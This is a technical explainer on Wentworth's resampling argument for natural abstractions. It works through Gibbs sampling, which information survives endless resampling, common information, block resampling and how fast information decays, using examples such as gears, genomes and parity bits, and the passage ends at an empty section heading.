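# Resampling arguments for natural abstraction: what information survives when each part of a system is repeatedly redrawn from the rest

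## What is the resampling argument?

The resampling argument is a probabilistic proposal about which facts about a complicated system make good summaries of it. A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, yet anyone who works with gearboxes can get by with about one number per gear, its speed of rotation. A summary like this, which keeps a little information about the system and drops the rest, is usually called an abstraction. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a way to find the information that good abstractions keep. His procedure erases one part of the system, replaces it with a fresh guess based on all the other parts, and repeats this with one part after another for a very long time. Any information about the original state that remains in the final state must have been present in the other parts each time a part was erased. Wentworth's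 idea is that abstractions consist of this surviving information.

The intuition behind the resampling argument starts from ordinary objects such as pencils. Someone can learn that pencils have a graphite core inside wood from any one of a great many pencils, and can then predict the inside of a great many others without cutting them open. Wentworth thinks this is what makes "pencil" a useful concept.

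The argument is motivated by a larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, set out ten months earlier in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of other minds, including artificial ones, would learn roughly the same summaries. A box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls illustrates the first part. The energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos wipes out all other information about where the balls were and how they moved.

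Wentworth's interest in the hypothesis comes from alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum states, so anyone who wants a machine to respect human values needs some way to translate between its concepts and ours. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he also offered everyday evidence for the hypothesis: a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many conceivable ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. So the baby must begin with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. This is good evidence about babies, but it leaves open whether a very different kind of mind would begin with the same expectations.

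### Some terms from probability

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, such as whether tomorrow's weather is rainy or dry. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of several variables. For the weather and whether a neighbour carries an umbrella, the probabilities might be 40% for rain with an umbrella, 10% for rain without, 10% for dry with an umbrella and 40% for dry without. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities for one variable once the others are known. If the neighbour has an umbrella, the probability of rain is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%.

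Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, as does the weather in this example, since rain and dry are equally likely. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the entropy of X. Seeing whether the neighbour has an umbrella changes the probability of rain from 50% to either 80% or 20%. This leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the umbrella and the weather share 0.28 bits. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and equals their whole entropy when each determines the other.

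A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one, as the next square in snakes and ladders depends on the current square and the die roll. Gibbs sampling is a Markov chain that draws samples from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of all the others. In the example, it could start from a rainy day, redraw the umbrella given rain, redraw the weather given the new umbrella, and repeat. Over a long run, the chain visits the four combinations 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the time. Statisticians use the method because drawing thousands of interdependent variables at once is often infeasible, while drawing one given the rest is often easy.

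### The procedure

Wentworth's procedure is Gibbs sampling with an unusual question at the end.

1. Take a joint distribution over variables X₁, …, X_N and draw one complete state from it. This is the starting state, X^0.
2. Pick one variable at random and throw away its value.
3. Draw a new value for that variable from its conditional distribution given the current values of all the others, which stay as they are.
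4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a long time.
5. Work out what the state at the end still reveals about X^0.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one resampling, or update, and N updates make a sweep. Many textbook versions of Gibbs sampling go through the variables in a fixed order, so a sweep redraws each of them once. Wentworth picks each variable at random, except in one calculation where he uses a fixed order to simplify the algebra.

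Write X^t for the state after t updates. If update t falls on variable i, the rule is

P(Xᵢ^t = x′ | X^(t−1) = x) = P(Xᵢ = x′ | every other variable has its value in x).

The left side describes the process. The right side comes from the original joint distribution, which stays the same throughout: the sampler learns nothing as it goes and never revises its model. The quantity of interest is then

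surviving information = I(X^0; X^∞),

where X^∞ stands for the state after arbitrarily many updates. Each update works only from the present state and some fresh randomness, so I(X^0; X^t) can never rise as t grows. It cannot fall below zero either. If it starts out finite it must therefore settle at some limit, and that limit is the surviving information.

Every state in the resampling process has the same distribution as the first, because the starting state comes from the joint distribution and each update draws from that distribution's conditionals. The system therefore doesn't become more disordered, and a snapshot of the gear after a billion updates still looks like an ordinary gear. But the link between the current state and the starting state weakens. In the umbrella example, the weather matches the original weather 68% of the time after one sweep and about 50.3% of the time after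 five, barely better than chance. A finite system with noise everywhere eventually loses all information about its starting state, so Wentworth works with an idealised system of infinitely many variables, at what he calls "physics-level rigor".

I(X^0; X^∞) is only an amount, some number of bits. To say what those bits are about, Wentworth brings in a function F of the starting state that retains everything in X^0 with any bearing on the end:

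P(X^∞ | X^0) = P(X^∞ | F(X^0)).

Someone who knows F(X^0) can predict the final state as well as someone who knows all of X^0. The starting state trivially satisfies this condition, so the interesting case is an F much smaller than the system. For a gear, the hope is that F is little more than the rotation speed.

Resampling takes place in a probability model and doesn't change the physical system. For example, given a distribution over a gear's possible states, we discard the value for one patch and draw a new one based on the rest. When a commenter asked why one would do this instead of simply building models that predict well, Wentworth replied that he was thinking of a "God's eye" model of the whole system. He wanted to develop clean mathematics for the abstractions within such a model first, and planned to return later to what an agent inside the system could infer.

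### Genomes and gears

Wentworth's first example is a collection of human genomes. We throw one away and redraw it based on the others. At most positions the others are all the same, so the new genome should match them. At a few positions they differ, and if 10% of them carry a particular mutation, the new genome will carry it with roughly 10% probability.

Suppose there are 1,001 genomes with two possible letters at a given position, and that before seeing any data the sampler gives every frequency of the mutation equal probability. If k of the other 1,000 genomes carry the mutation, the redrawn one carries it with probability (k + 1) / 1,002. For k = 100 that is 10.1%. For k = 0 it is 0.1%, so even when all the other genomes have the same letter, there is a small chance that the redrawn one will differ. An update leaves the common sequence and the approximate frequency of the mutation almost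 unchanged. But once the sampler has redrawn a person's genome, the only remaining clue to whether that person had the mutation is how common it was in the group.

The genomes in this example are redundant only if the sampler is still uncertain about what they have in common. Another commenter could not tell which distributions Wentworth had in mind, and asked whether the genomes of two random humans would not just be two draws from the same distribution of all human genomes. They would, but if the sampler had known every frequency in that distribution exactly from the beginning, the genomes would be independent in this simple model. The other 1,000 would then be no help in redrawing the missing one, and the mutual information between any two genomes would be zero. The common sequence would be part of the model rather than something the genomes carry information about. Redundancy in this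 argument is therefore always relative to a joint distribution.

The second example is the gear. Let Xᵢ be the approximate positions and velocities of the atoms in patch i, a nanometre-sized spot on the surface with about a hundred atoms. Averaging the motion of a patch's atoms around the gear's centre gives an estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. If the sampler discards one patch, the others still determine the rotation speed, so the sampler redraws the missing atoms with an average motion that matches. It replaces their individual rattling with new, plausible rattling, so the details of the old rattling are lost, except for any traces in neighbouring patches.

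Wentworth's claim that any single patch gives a "reasonably-precise estimate" of the rotation seems too strong for patches this small. At room temperature, heat alone makes the average velocity of a hundred iron atoms fluctuate by about 20 metres per second in any given direction. The rim of a gear with a five-centimetre radius, turning 3,000 times a minute, moves at about 16 metres per second, so one patch would provide almost no information about its rotation. Combining ten thousand patches would reduce the error to about 0.2 metres per second.

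The example still works despite this, because the procedure never relies on one patch alone. Each update erases a single variable and keeps all the others. The procedure therefore requires only weak redundancy, meaning that a quantity can be computed, exactly or nearly, after any one variable is deleted. The pencil intuition suggests the more demanding condition of strong redundancy, where any one variable alone is enough to compute the quantity. In a gear with very many small patches, the rotation speed is weakly but not strongly redundant. With larger patches, it would be both.

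### Where the idea came from

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* presents the intuition about pencils first and the procedure second, but Wentworth found them in the reverse order. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), he had argued that information passing through many successive layers of a system either gets through almost perfectly or disappears. He then noticed that if a message reaches the hundredth layer intact, each of the ninety-nine layers before it must have contained the message too. If any one layer is erased, its neighbours therefore have enough information to restore its copy of the message. This led him to resampling, and only afterwards to the thought that abstraction might simply be redundancy.

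Wentworth took the agreement between these two descriptions, information that travels far and information with many copies, as strong evidence that he was on the right track. It is some evidence, but he derived the second description from the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been reached independently.

People normally use Gibbs sampling to draw from a joint distribution. The starting state is usually arbitrary, so they discard the early part of the run, and they regard the sampler as broken if its state still depends on the start after a million updates. Wentworth, by contrast, is interested in the information about the starting state that survives that long. People have run these algorithms on large models for decades and have seen when this information is slow to disappear, and Wentworth invites readers with that experience to use it to check his looser mathematics.

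### What the argument claims

The central claim is that repeated resampling preserves exactly the redundant information. This requires both that sufficiently redundant information survives the updates and that redundancy is the only reason information survives. Practitioners' experience with slow samplers is directly relevant to the second requirement.

The argument also requires the other information to disappear quickly. Real systems are finite, so in practice "surviving" has to mean lasting much longer than the rest. If information about the vibrations of individual atoms lasted nearly as long as information about the gear's rotation, there would be no good point at which to stop resampling and read off the abstraction.

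The final claim, which makes the others interesting, is that natural abstractions are functions of the information that survives resampling. Mathematics can establish what a given joint distribution retains under resampling, but whether people or trained neural networks build their concepts from that information is an empirical question.

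## Which information survives endless resampling?

Consider a finite system, with finitely many variables that each have finitely many possible values. Draw a dot for every state that has positive probability, and join two dots with a line when the states differ in exactly one variable. This gives a map of every move that resampling can make, because an update changes at most one variable and never produces an impossible state. The map may hang together in one piece or fall into several, which mathematicians call connected components. Let C be the component that contains the starting state. Then

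surviving information = I(X^0; X^∞) = H(C).

After endless resampling, the state still reveals which component the process started in, and it reveals nothing else about the start.

The smallest example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a fair coin toss and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, the only possible states are heads with "H" and tails with "T". These differ in both variables, so no line joins them and each is a separate component. They are equally likely, so H(C) is one bit. The bit survives resampling because a coin redrawn given "H" comes up heads, and a record redrawn given heads is "H".

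If the record is wrong 10% of the time, all four combinations are possible. One update can turn heads with "H" into heads with "T", and another can turn that into tails with "T". The map now connects all four combinations, so C has only one possible value and zero bits survive, even though the coin and the record still share 0.53 bits in any snapshot.

Errors in one direction are enough to erase the information. Suppose heads always produces an "H", while tails produces an "H" by mistake 10% of the time. Heads with "T" is now impossible, but resampling can still move between heads with "H" and tails with "T" by passing through tails with "H", so again nothing survives.

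### Why the component survives and nothing else does

Each update either moves the system along a line on the map or leaves it where it is, so the system never leaves the component where it started. Anyone who sees the final state can therefore determine C.

To see that everything else disappears, take two states x and y in the same component. A path of lines leads from x to y, and the process has some chance of following it, because each step only needs the random choice to fall on the right variable and the redraw to give the right value. The process can also stand still, by redrawing the value it has just discarded, so it can't get locked into a regular cycle. A standard theorem about finite Markov chains says that a process with these two properties settles into one long-run distribution, wherever in the component it began. Here that is the original distribution restricted to the component:

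P(X^∞ = y | X^0 = x) = P(X = y | C = the component of x).

The starting state x appears on the right only through its component. Learning the start therefore reduces the uncertainty about the end from H(X) to H(X | C), and

I(X^0; X^∞) = H(X) − H(X | C) = I(X; C) = H(C),

where the last step holds because a state determines its own component. The same proof works if the process goes through the variables in a fixed order, since during any sweep all but one of them may happen to redraw their old values. For finite systems, C is also the smallest possible version of Wentworth's F, the function of the starting state that retains everything with any bearing on the end.

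It remains to connect components with redundancy. Say that a quantity f(X) survives intact if no sequence of updates can change its value. This means that f has a single value throughout each component, so that C determines it. Such quantities are exactly the weakly redundant ones, which anyone could still compute after deleting any one variable:

- Suppose f is weakly redundant. An update on variable i leaves all the other variables alone, and they determine f, so f keeps its value. This is true for every i, so f survives intact.
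- Suppose f survives intact. Delete variable i and consider all the values that could fill the gap. The completed states differ from one another only in variable i, so they lie in one component and give f the same value. The remaining variables therefore determine f.

C is the most detailed weakly redundant quantity, since every other one is a function of it. So for finite systems, Wentworth's central claim is a theorem, provided that "redundant" means weakly redundant and allows no error.

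Mak and Hobert (2026), in *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers*, describe resampling geometrically, with functions of the state as vectors. Redrawing variable i replaces a function with its average over the new value of that variable, which projects the function at right angles onto the space of functions that ignore variable i. Repeating this for all the variables leaves only the part of the function that lies in every one of these spaces. Mak and Hobert take that part to be a constant, which is correct when the map is connected but not for the coin and its perfect record. "The coin landed heads" and "the record is H" are always true together, so they count as one function. The first version ignores the record and the second ignores the coin, so the function lies in both spaces even though it isn't constant.

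### Common information

With only two variables, deleting one leaves the other, so a weakly redundant quantity is one that each variable determines by itself. Péter Gács and János Körner studied this case in 1973. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give their definition of common information as

K(X; Y) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(Y).

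Here W is a label that can be computed from X alone or from Y alone, always with the same result, and K is the entropy of the most detailed such label.

One example is a road junction with two camera systems from different manufacturers. One system labels a passing sedan "car", while the other has separate labels for sedans and SUVs. The most detailed labels the two systems can always agree on are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". If we start with "car" and "sedan" and repeatedly resample each label from the other, the second may change to "SUV", but both will always describe a light vehicle.

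*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), a cryptography paper, defines the common label W through a different graph. The values of X are on one side, the values of Y are on the other, and a line joins every possible pair. W is the component that contains the pair (X, Y). Each line corresponds to a dot on the resampling map, and two lines that share an end correspond to two states that differ in at most one variable. The components of the graph therefore match those of the map, so for two variables C is the Gács–Körner label.

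*Trivial intersection of σ-fields and Gibbs sampling* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2009) proves a version of this result that also covers continuous variables. It shows that averages over a long run of the two-variable sampler converge to the true averages if and only if the only events X and Y share have probability 0 or 1. The proof uses an older theorem by Burkholder and Chow, which says that any forecast averaged alternately over Y given X and over X given Y approaches the forecast someone would make from the shared events alone.

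Wentworth had made much the same observation without the 1973 terminology. He wrote that the information conserved indefinitely consists of the values of deterministic constraints, which are quantities that each of two parts of the system determines with certainty. He said this could be proved but didn't give the proof. When there are N variables, with N greater than two, the parts are the N overlapping collections that each leave out one variable. The surviving information is the common information of all N collections.

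### Why noise leaves nothing

In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, no information survives endless resampling. Resampling can turn any state x into any other state y by changing the first variable to its value in y, then the second, and so on. Every intermediate state is possible by assumption, so this path exists and has at most N steps. All states are therefore connected, and H(C) = 0.

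The proof doesn't use the probabilities of the states. Whether a quantity survives depends only on which combinations of states are possible, and the probabilities affect only how many bits it contains. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time keeps 0.47 bits if its result is perfectly recorded. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Gács–Körner measure "simultaneously rigorous and useless" for this reason. In one of its examples, the second of two identical fair bits is replaced 1% of the time with an independent coin toss. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the common information falls to zero.

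Continuous variables usually behave the same way. Karakasis and Saad point out that two variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, have no common information unless one determines the other exactly. At a correlation of 0.999, they have about 4.5 bits of mutual information, but none of it survives endless resampling.

With continuous variables, information can survive resampling even when a scatter plot of X and Y would show no gaps at any magnification. Berti and colleagues divide the numbers between 0 and 1 into two sets, each of which takes up part of every interval, however short, and require X and Y to come from the same set. Every small rectangle of values then has positive probability, but resampling never changes which set the values belong to.

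The theorem is a problem for Wentworth's two main examples, because it implies that resampling eventually destroys the shared information in both. A redrawn genome always has a small chance of differing from all the others, so every combination of letters is possible, and the process eventually loses the common sequence completely. Similarly, heat can give the atoms in a patch of a gear almost any average velocity, though large deviations are extremely rare, so a finite number of patches eventually loses the rotation speed. Wentworth therefore turned to infinitely many variables, and his argument depends on how slowly information is lost when there are many variables.

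Finite systems can retain a great deal of information, as the perfect record shows, but only if some combinations are strictly impossible. One commenter on his post took him to mean that they can retain none, which is too strong.

### Redundancy without copies

The surviving information is harder to guess with three or more variables. Suppose three bits always contain an even number of ones, with the four possible states 000, 011, 101 and 110 equally likely. Any two of these states differ in exactly two places, so the map has four dots and no lines, and H(C) is two bits, which is all the entropy the system has. Redrawing a bit never changes it, because the other two bits determine its value.

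Yet knowing one bit doesn't help predict any other. If the first bit is 1, the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. With 1,001 bits and the same rule, 1,000 bits of information survive, even though any thousand of the variables are independent coin tosses. Payment card numbers similarly end in a check digit, which makes it possible to work out any one missing digit from the others, so a card number would survive resampling in full.

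The parity system is very different from the pencil example. A single variable gives no information about the rest of the system, and the information that survives resampling is as large as the system itself.

Duplicates cause a similar problem. If k independent fair bits are each stored twice, in 2k variables, changing a bit means changing both copies. Any two possible states therefore differ in at least two places, and all k bits survive. When k is a million, a million unrelated facts survive, each stored in only two places. DNA is a natural example, because each base on one strand determines its partner on the other. If each variable in Wentworth's example were one base on one strand instead of a whole genome, and the pairing were perfect, all the mutations that distinguish one person from the rest would survive.

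The information in these systems is weakly but not strongly redundant. Useful information is often like this too, at least approximately. *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, a later post, gives the example of a biased die, where 999 rolls provide about as much information about the bias as 1,000 rolls do. A coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 shows the gap between weak and strong redundancy. A thousand tosses provide 4.38 bits about that probability, and leaving one out loses less than a thousandth of a bit, but a single toss provides only 0.28 bits.

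The same difference came up in the comments on *Natural latents*, another later post, where a reader worried that a redundancy condition would admit only universal generalisations, since nobody can discover a statistical difference between men and women by meeting one of each. The reply was that the weak condition concerns averages in a large sample, which stay nearly the same when any one person is left out. Only the strong condition would require something close to a universal generalisation. Requiring strong redundancy would therefore exclude the parity system and the duplicates, but also many of the statistical facts that people use.

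### Redrawing several variables at once

An obvious remedy, which Wentworth has also proposed, is to redraw several variables together given the rest (block resampling). If the process can redraw any b variables at once, the theorem carries over if we join two states whenever they differ in at most b places. By the same proof, a quantity survives intact if and only if it can be computed from the remaining variables no matter which b variables are deleted.

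If we redraw the parity system's bits two at a time, no information about its initial state survives. When the third bit is 0, the first two can be 00 or 11, so one update can turn 000 into 110. Any two of the four states differ in exactly two bits, so lines now join every pair of states and the map is connected.

Updates that redraw two variables at once also erase all k duplicated bits. Each update has a 1/(2k − 1) chance of picking both copies of the same bit. When it does, no other variable carries information about that bit, so its new value is a fresh coin toss. Given enough time, this happens to every bit.

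If each bit were stored three times, it would survive resampling in blocks of two but not in blocks of three. In general, resampling in blocks of b erases any independent bit with b or fewer copies.

| System | Blocks of one | Blocks of two | Blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and perfect record | 1 bit | 0 | – |
| Coin and record with 10% errors | 0 | 0 | – |
| Three bits with even parity | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
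| k bits, each stored twice | k bits | 0 | 0 |
| k bits, each stored three times | k bits | k bits | 0 |
| Seven-bit Hamming code | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |

The last row shows that resampling in larger blocks doesn't remove everything that resembles the parity system. The Hamming code, a standard way to protect data from errors, adds three check bits to four bits of data. Any two valid strings differ in at least three places, so any five of the seven bits determine the other two. If the data is random, all of it therefore survives resampling in blocks of two. But any three of the seven bits are independent coin tosses, so knowing two of them reveals nothing about the third.

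The largest blocks contain N − 1 variables, so every update redraws all the variables except one. A quantity then survives only if each variable alone determines it, which is exact strong redundancy. Karakasis and Saad extend the Gács–Körner definition to many variables in the same way. Increasing the block size therefore moves the condition for survival from weak redundancy to strong redundancy, which can reduce what survives but never add to it.

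The blocks must be able to be any set of b variables. The blocked samplers that Mak and Hobert describe usually divide the variables into fixed groups, and then block size alone doesn't reliably predict which information survives. For example, if one group holds one copy of each duplicated bit and another group holds the second copies, all k bits survive even though every update redraws half of the system.

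The answer also depends on which variables describe the system. We could equally well describe the three parity bits by the first bit, the second bit, and whether the total is even. The first two are independent coin tosses and the third never changes, so resampling these variables one at a time preserves no information, whereas resampling the original three bits preserves two bits of information.

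*Connectedness conditions for the convergence of the Gibbs sampler* (Hobert, Robert and Goutis, 1997) addresses this problem for continuous variables. It shows that a sampler can converge under every smooth change of variables only if the region of possible states is connected. For example, suppose a point must lie in one of two separate discs. If the discs are side by side, the sampler can jump between them by redrawing the horizontal coordinate. But if the axes are turned by 45 degrees and the discs are far enough apart, no line parallel to either new axis touches both discs, so the sampler never leaves the one it started in.

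No one has given a principled way to choose the block size. People can recognise a dog in a photograph with a third of the pixels missing, but not from any one pixel, so for concepts like "dog" the right size is presumably somewhere between one pixel and all of them. A fixed number of variables won't work, because the share of the system it covers depends on how finely the system is divided. If every pixel is split into four, a block that used to cover four of the original pixels may cover only one. A fixed proportion is less affected by finer division, but someone still has to choose it. For an infinite system, one could require a quantity to survive redrawing blocks of every finite size. In a finite system, this would include redrawing all the variables at once, which preserves nothing.

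## How fast is everything else lost?

A noisy finite system eventually loses all information about its initial state, so a gear's rotation speed can stand out from the rattling of its atoms only by lasting much longer.

Variables that share nothing set the baseline. Take n independent coins and redraw one at random in each update. Any given coin escapes an update with probability 1 − 1/n, so the chance that it is still untouched after t updates is

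(1 − 1/n)^t ≈ e^(−t/n).

The share of coins not yet redrawn is 37% after one sweep and 0.7% after five. A redrawn coin is independent of its old value, so these percentages are also the correlations between a coin's present value and its first one. Redrawing every coin takes a little longer, because in a large system a few coins are missed for a while by chance. After T sweeps about n·e^(−T) coins are untouched, and this number falls to one when T = ln n, which is roughly 7 sweeps for a thousand coins and 14 for a million.

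### The loss rate of a quantity

When variables depend on one another, the lifetime of a quantity f(X) depends on how well the rest of the system can restore it. Let Var(f | all but i) be the variance that f still has once every variable except i is known. Then define

loss rate of f = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Var(f | all but i)] / Var(f).

Each expectation in the sum is the mean squared error of the best guess at f after deleting variable i. The loss rate is therefore the share of f's variance that cannot be recovered after deleting one variable at random. It is zero exactly when f is weakly redundant with no error, so a small loss rate is a natural definition of approximate weak redundancy.

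For n independent fair coins, the number of heads has a loss rate of 1/n, because deleting a coin leaves only that coin's contribution unknown. The parity of the number of heads (whether it is even or odd) has a loss rate of 1, because deleting any coin leaves the parity completely uncertain. A single update therefore erases all information about the original parity.

The loss rate also gives the speed of forgetting. Suppose an update redraws variable i. The old and new values of f are then two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, so they have in common only what the other variables predict. Averaged over i, the correlation between f before and after one update is exactly 1 minus the loss rate. After t updates,

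correlation of f with its starting value ≥ (1 − loss rate)^t.

This is an inequality because f may be a blend of parts that fade at different speeds. Under random resampling, f splits into uncorrelated parts, each of which shrinks by its own fixed factor in every update. The factors all lie between 0 and 1, and the average of their t-th powers is at least the t-th power of their average. If half of f's variance never fades and the other half disappears at once, the correlation is 0.5 after both one update and ten, while the bound has dropped to 0.001 by the tenth. So a quantity with a small loss rate must last a long time, but one with a large loss rate may too.

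### The slowest quantity

The spectral gap is the smallest loss rate of any quantity that isn't constant. The quantity lost most slowly keeps a fraction 1 − gap of its correlation in each update, so the relaxation time is about 1/gap updates. If the map of possible states splits into several components, the gap is zero, because the system never leaves the component it starts in.

*Entropy contraction of the Gibbs sampler under log-concavity* (Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella, 2024) proves that the gap is at most 1/n, and equals 1/n only when all the variables are independent. The bound holds because a quantity that depends on a single variable can change only when the update picks that variable, so its loss rate is at most 1/n. If the variables are dependent, some quantity lasts longer than the state of an independent coin would.

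The extra life may be slight, however. Blanca and Rafid (2026), in *Optimal mixing of the systematic scan dynamics via approximate tensorization of entropy*, study systems with a constant C such that

Var(f) ≤ C Σᵢ E[Var(f | all but i)] for every f.

In other words, no quantity has a loss rate below 1/(Cn). Blanca and Rafid prove that if each variable also interacts directly with at most Δ others, one sweep in any fixed order reduces the variance of every forecast by a fraction of at least 1/(1 + CΔ²). With C = 2 and Δ = 4, that is at least 3% per sweep, however many variables the system has. Under a stronger condition of the same kind and some technical assumptions, the sampler also gets close to its long-run distribution within about log n sweeps from any starting state.

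Wentworth's procedure finds no abstractions in systems like these. Even when the system is very large and neighbouring variables are noticeably correlated, no quantity's lifetime grows with the size of the system.

### From correlations to bits

A correlation tracks one quantity, whereas Wentworth's definition counts all the information that the final state retains about the initial state. Standard results on mixing times don't directly settle how fast that information is lost, because they describe how quickly the distribution of the state approaches its long-run form from a given starting point. Here the initial state already has the long-run distribution, and we need to know when the initial and final states become independent. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same distinction for another family of samplers.

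Liang, Mitra and Wibisono (2024), in *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, connect the two problems through relative entropy, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. For each possible starting state, compare the distribution of the final state given that start with its distribution when the start is unknown. The average of these relative entropies is the mutual information. So if every update is certain to cut relative entropy by at least a fraction δ, mutual information falls at least as fast:

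I(X^0; X^t) ≤ (1 − δ)^t H(X).

For 100 independent fair coins, δ is at least 1/100, and the bound falls from 100 bits to one bit after about 460 updates, or 4.6 sweeps. The spectral gap alone gives a weaker bound, which doesn't fall to one bit until about 3,450 updates, because the gap doesn't rule out that all functions of the 2^100 states fade as slowly as the slowest one.

In some systems, entropy decays more slowly than the gap suggests. *Entropy Contractions in Markov Chains* (Caputo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guaranteed fraction δ is at most twice the gap but can be smaller than the gap by any factor. A large gap therefore guarantees that every correlation fades quickly, but a comparably good guarantee for the total number of bits requires an entropy bound.

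When the variables are continuous, I(X^0; X^t) stays infinite as long as there is any chance that some variable has not yet been redrawn, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. We can instead measure the information that remains about U, a rounded version of the starting state. The lemma of Liang and colleagues applies to anything that influences the process only through its starting state, so I(U; X^t) ≤ (1 − δ)^t H(U).

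Ascolani and colleagues prove that δ is at least 1/(κn) for smooth, single-peaked distributions that fall away at least as fast as a bell curve. Here κ is the condition number, roughly the squared ratio of the distribution's widest spread to its narrowest. The relaxation time is therefore at most about κ sweeps, regardless of the number of variables. If a hundred variables all stay close to one shared number, this redundancy makes their joint distribution a long thin ridge, so κ is large. A statistician would call this problem badly conditioned and look for better coordinates, but Wentworth considers the long direction of the ridge to be the abstraction.

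### One length, many measurements

Wentworth works through a case of this kind in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The system consists of a stick's unknown length and n measurements of it, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. Each sweep redraws the length given the measurements, then redraws every measurement given the new length.

The new length differs from the old average of the measurements by about σ/√n, and the new average differs from the new length by about the same amount. The average therefore takes a random step of about σ√(2/n) per sweep. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so the total drift after T sweeps is about σ√(2T/n). With 100 measurements, each accurate to a millimetre, the average moves by about 0.14 mm in one sweep, 1 mm in 50 sweeps and 10 mm in 5,000.

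Wentworth concludes that the starting length is forgotten once the number of sweeps is much larger than n. This is correct if a drift of a few σ counts as forgetting, but whether it does depends on how uncertain the length was initially. He treats every length as equally likely, which leaves no natural scale to compare the drift with. If the length instead has a bell-shaped prior with standard deviation τ, the answer can be calculated exactly.

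The rate comes from a theorem about two-variable samplers that Liu, Wong and Kong published in 1994. *Convergence Rates of Two-Component MCMC Samplers* (Qin and Jones, 2020) restates and extends it. The maximal correlation of X and Y is the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. Over a long run, each fixed-order sweep multiplies the slowest-decaying correlation by the square of this number. The weather and the neighbour's umbrella have a maximal correlation of 0.6, so a correlation of 0.36 remains after one sweep, which is why the weather then matched the original 68% of the time.

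For the stick, X is the length and Y is the whole set of measurements. The square of their maximal correlation is

nτ² / (nτ² + σ²),

which gives a relaxation time of about nτ²/σ² sweeps. When the prior uncertainty is the same size as the error of one measurement, this is n sweeps, as Wentworth said. But if someone knows the stick's length in advance only to within a centimetre and takes 100 measurements accurate to a millimetre, the relaxation time is 10,000 sweeps.

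The order of updates matters much less. Qin and Jones show that with two variables, a fixed-order sweep of two updates reduces the slowest correlation by at least as much as four random updates. Their proof doesn't extend to more variables, but the Gaussian formula from Ascolani and colleagues gives a similar result for the stick with τ = σ and n = 100, where the relaxation time is about 201 sweeps with random updates and 100 in fixed order.

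The result also holds for distributions other than bell curves. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, analyse a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and n tosses of it. They find that the slowest correlation to decay is multiplied by 1 − 2/(n + 2) each sweep, so the relaxation time is about n/2 sweeps. They also prove that, starting from n heads, a number of sweeps proportional to n is necessary and sufficient to approach the long-run distribution. For 100 tosses, the process is still measurably far from that distribution after 50 sweeps and within 2% of it after 200.

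### When the shared quantity is not a variable

The stick's length was itself one of the variables. In a gear, no single variable contains the rotation speed, so a closer model leaves the shared quantity out. Let

Xᵢ = θ + noiseᵢ, for i = 1, …, n,

where θ and all the noise terms are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of variance 1. The system contains the Xᵢ but not θ.

Consider the sum S of all the variables. Its variance is n² from θ, which enters every term, plus n from the noise. If we delete Xᵢ, the other variables predict it with an error variance of 1 + 1/n, and the error in S is the same. The loss rate of S is therefore

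(1 + 1/n) / (n² + n) = 1/n².

For n = 100, deleting a variable leaves only 0.01% of the sum's variance unexplained.

The sum is one of the basic quantities, so each update multiplies its correlation with the start by exactly 1 − 1/n². The deviations of the variables from their average are also basic quantities, and each update multiplies their correlation with the start by 1 − 1/n − 1/n². For n = 100, the relaxation time is 10,000 updates (100 sweeps) for the sum and 99 updates (about one sweep) for the deviations. In general, the sum lasts n + 1 times as long as the deviations.

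After ten sweeps, the sum still has a correlation of 0.90 with its starting value, while the correlation for the deviations has fallen to 0.00004. A single variable such as X₁ is half shared and half private. By then it has lost the private half but kept nearly all of the shared half, so its correlation is 0.46. The lower bound based on X₁'s own loss rate is only 0.006.

The calculation also works when the signal is weaker or stronger than the noise. If s is the variance of θ divided by the variance of the noise in one variable, the relaxation time of the sum is

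1 + (n − 1)s sweeps.

Information about θ therefore lasts many sweeps only if n·s is large, but s itself can be small. When s is 0.01, a system of 100 variables loses this information after about two sweeps, hardly later than it loses the private noise. A million variables with the same weak signal retain it for 10,000 sweeps.

For the nanometre patches on the gear, s is 0.64 if the rim's speed is uncertain by about 16 metres per second and thermal fluctuations are about 20 metres per second. With ten thousand patches, the relaxation time would then be 6,400 sweeps for the rotation and about one sweep for each patch's own thermal motion. This assumes that the patches are independent once the rotation is known. Neighbouring pieces of metal are not, so the thermal motion would actually take somewhat longer to relax.

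### Noisy copies of a bit

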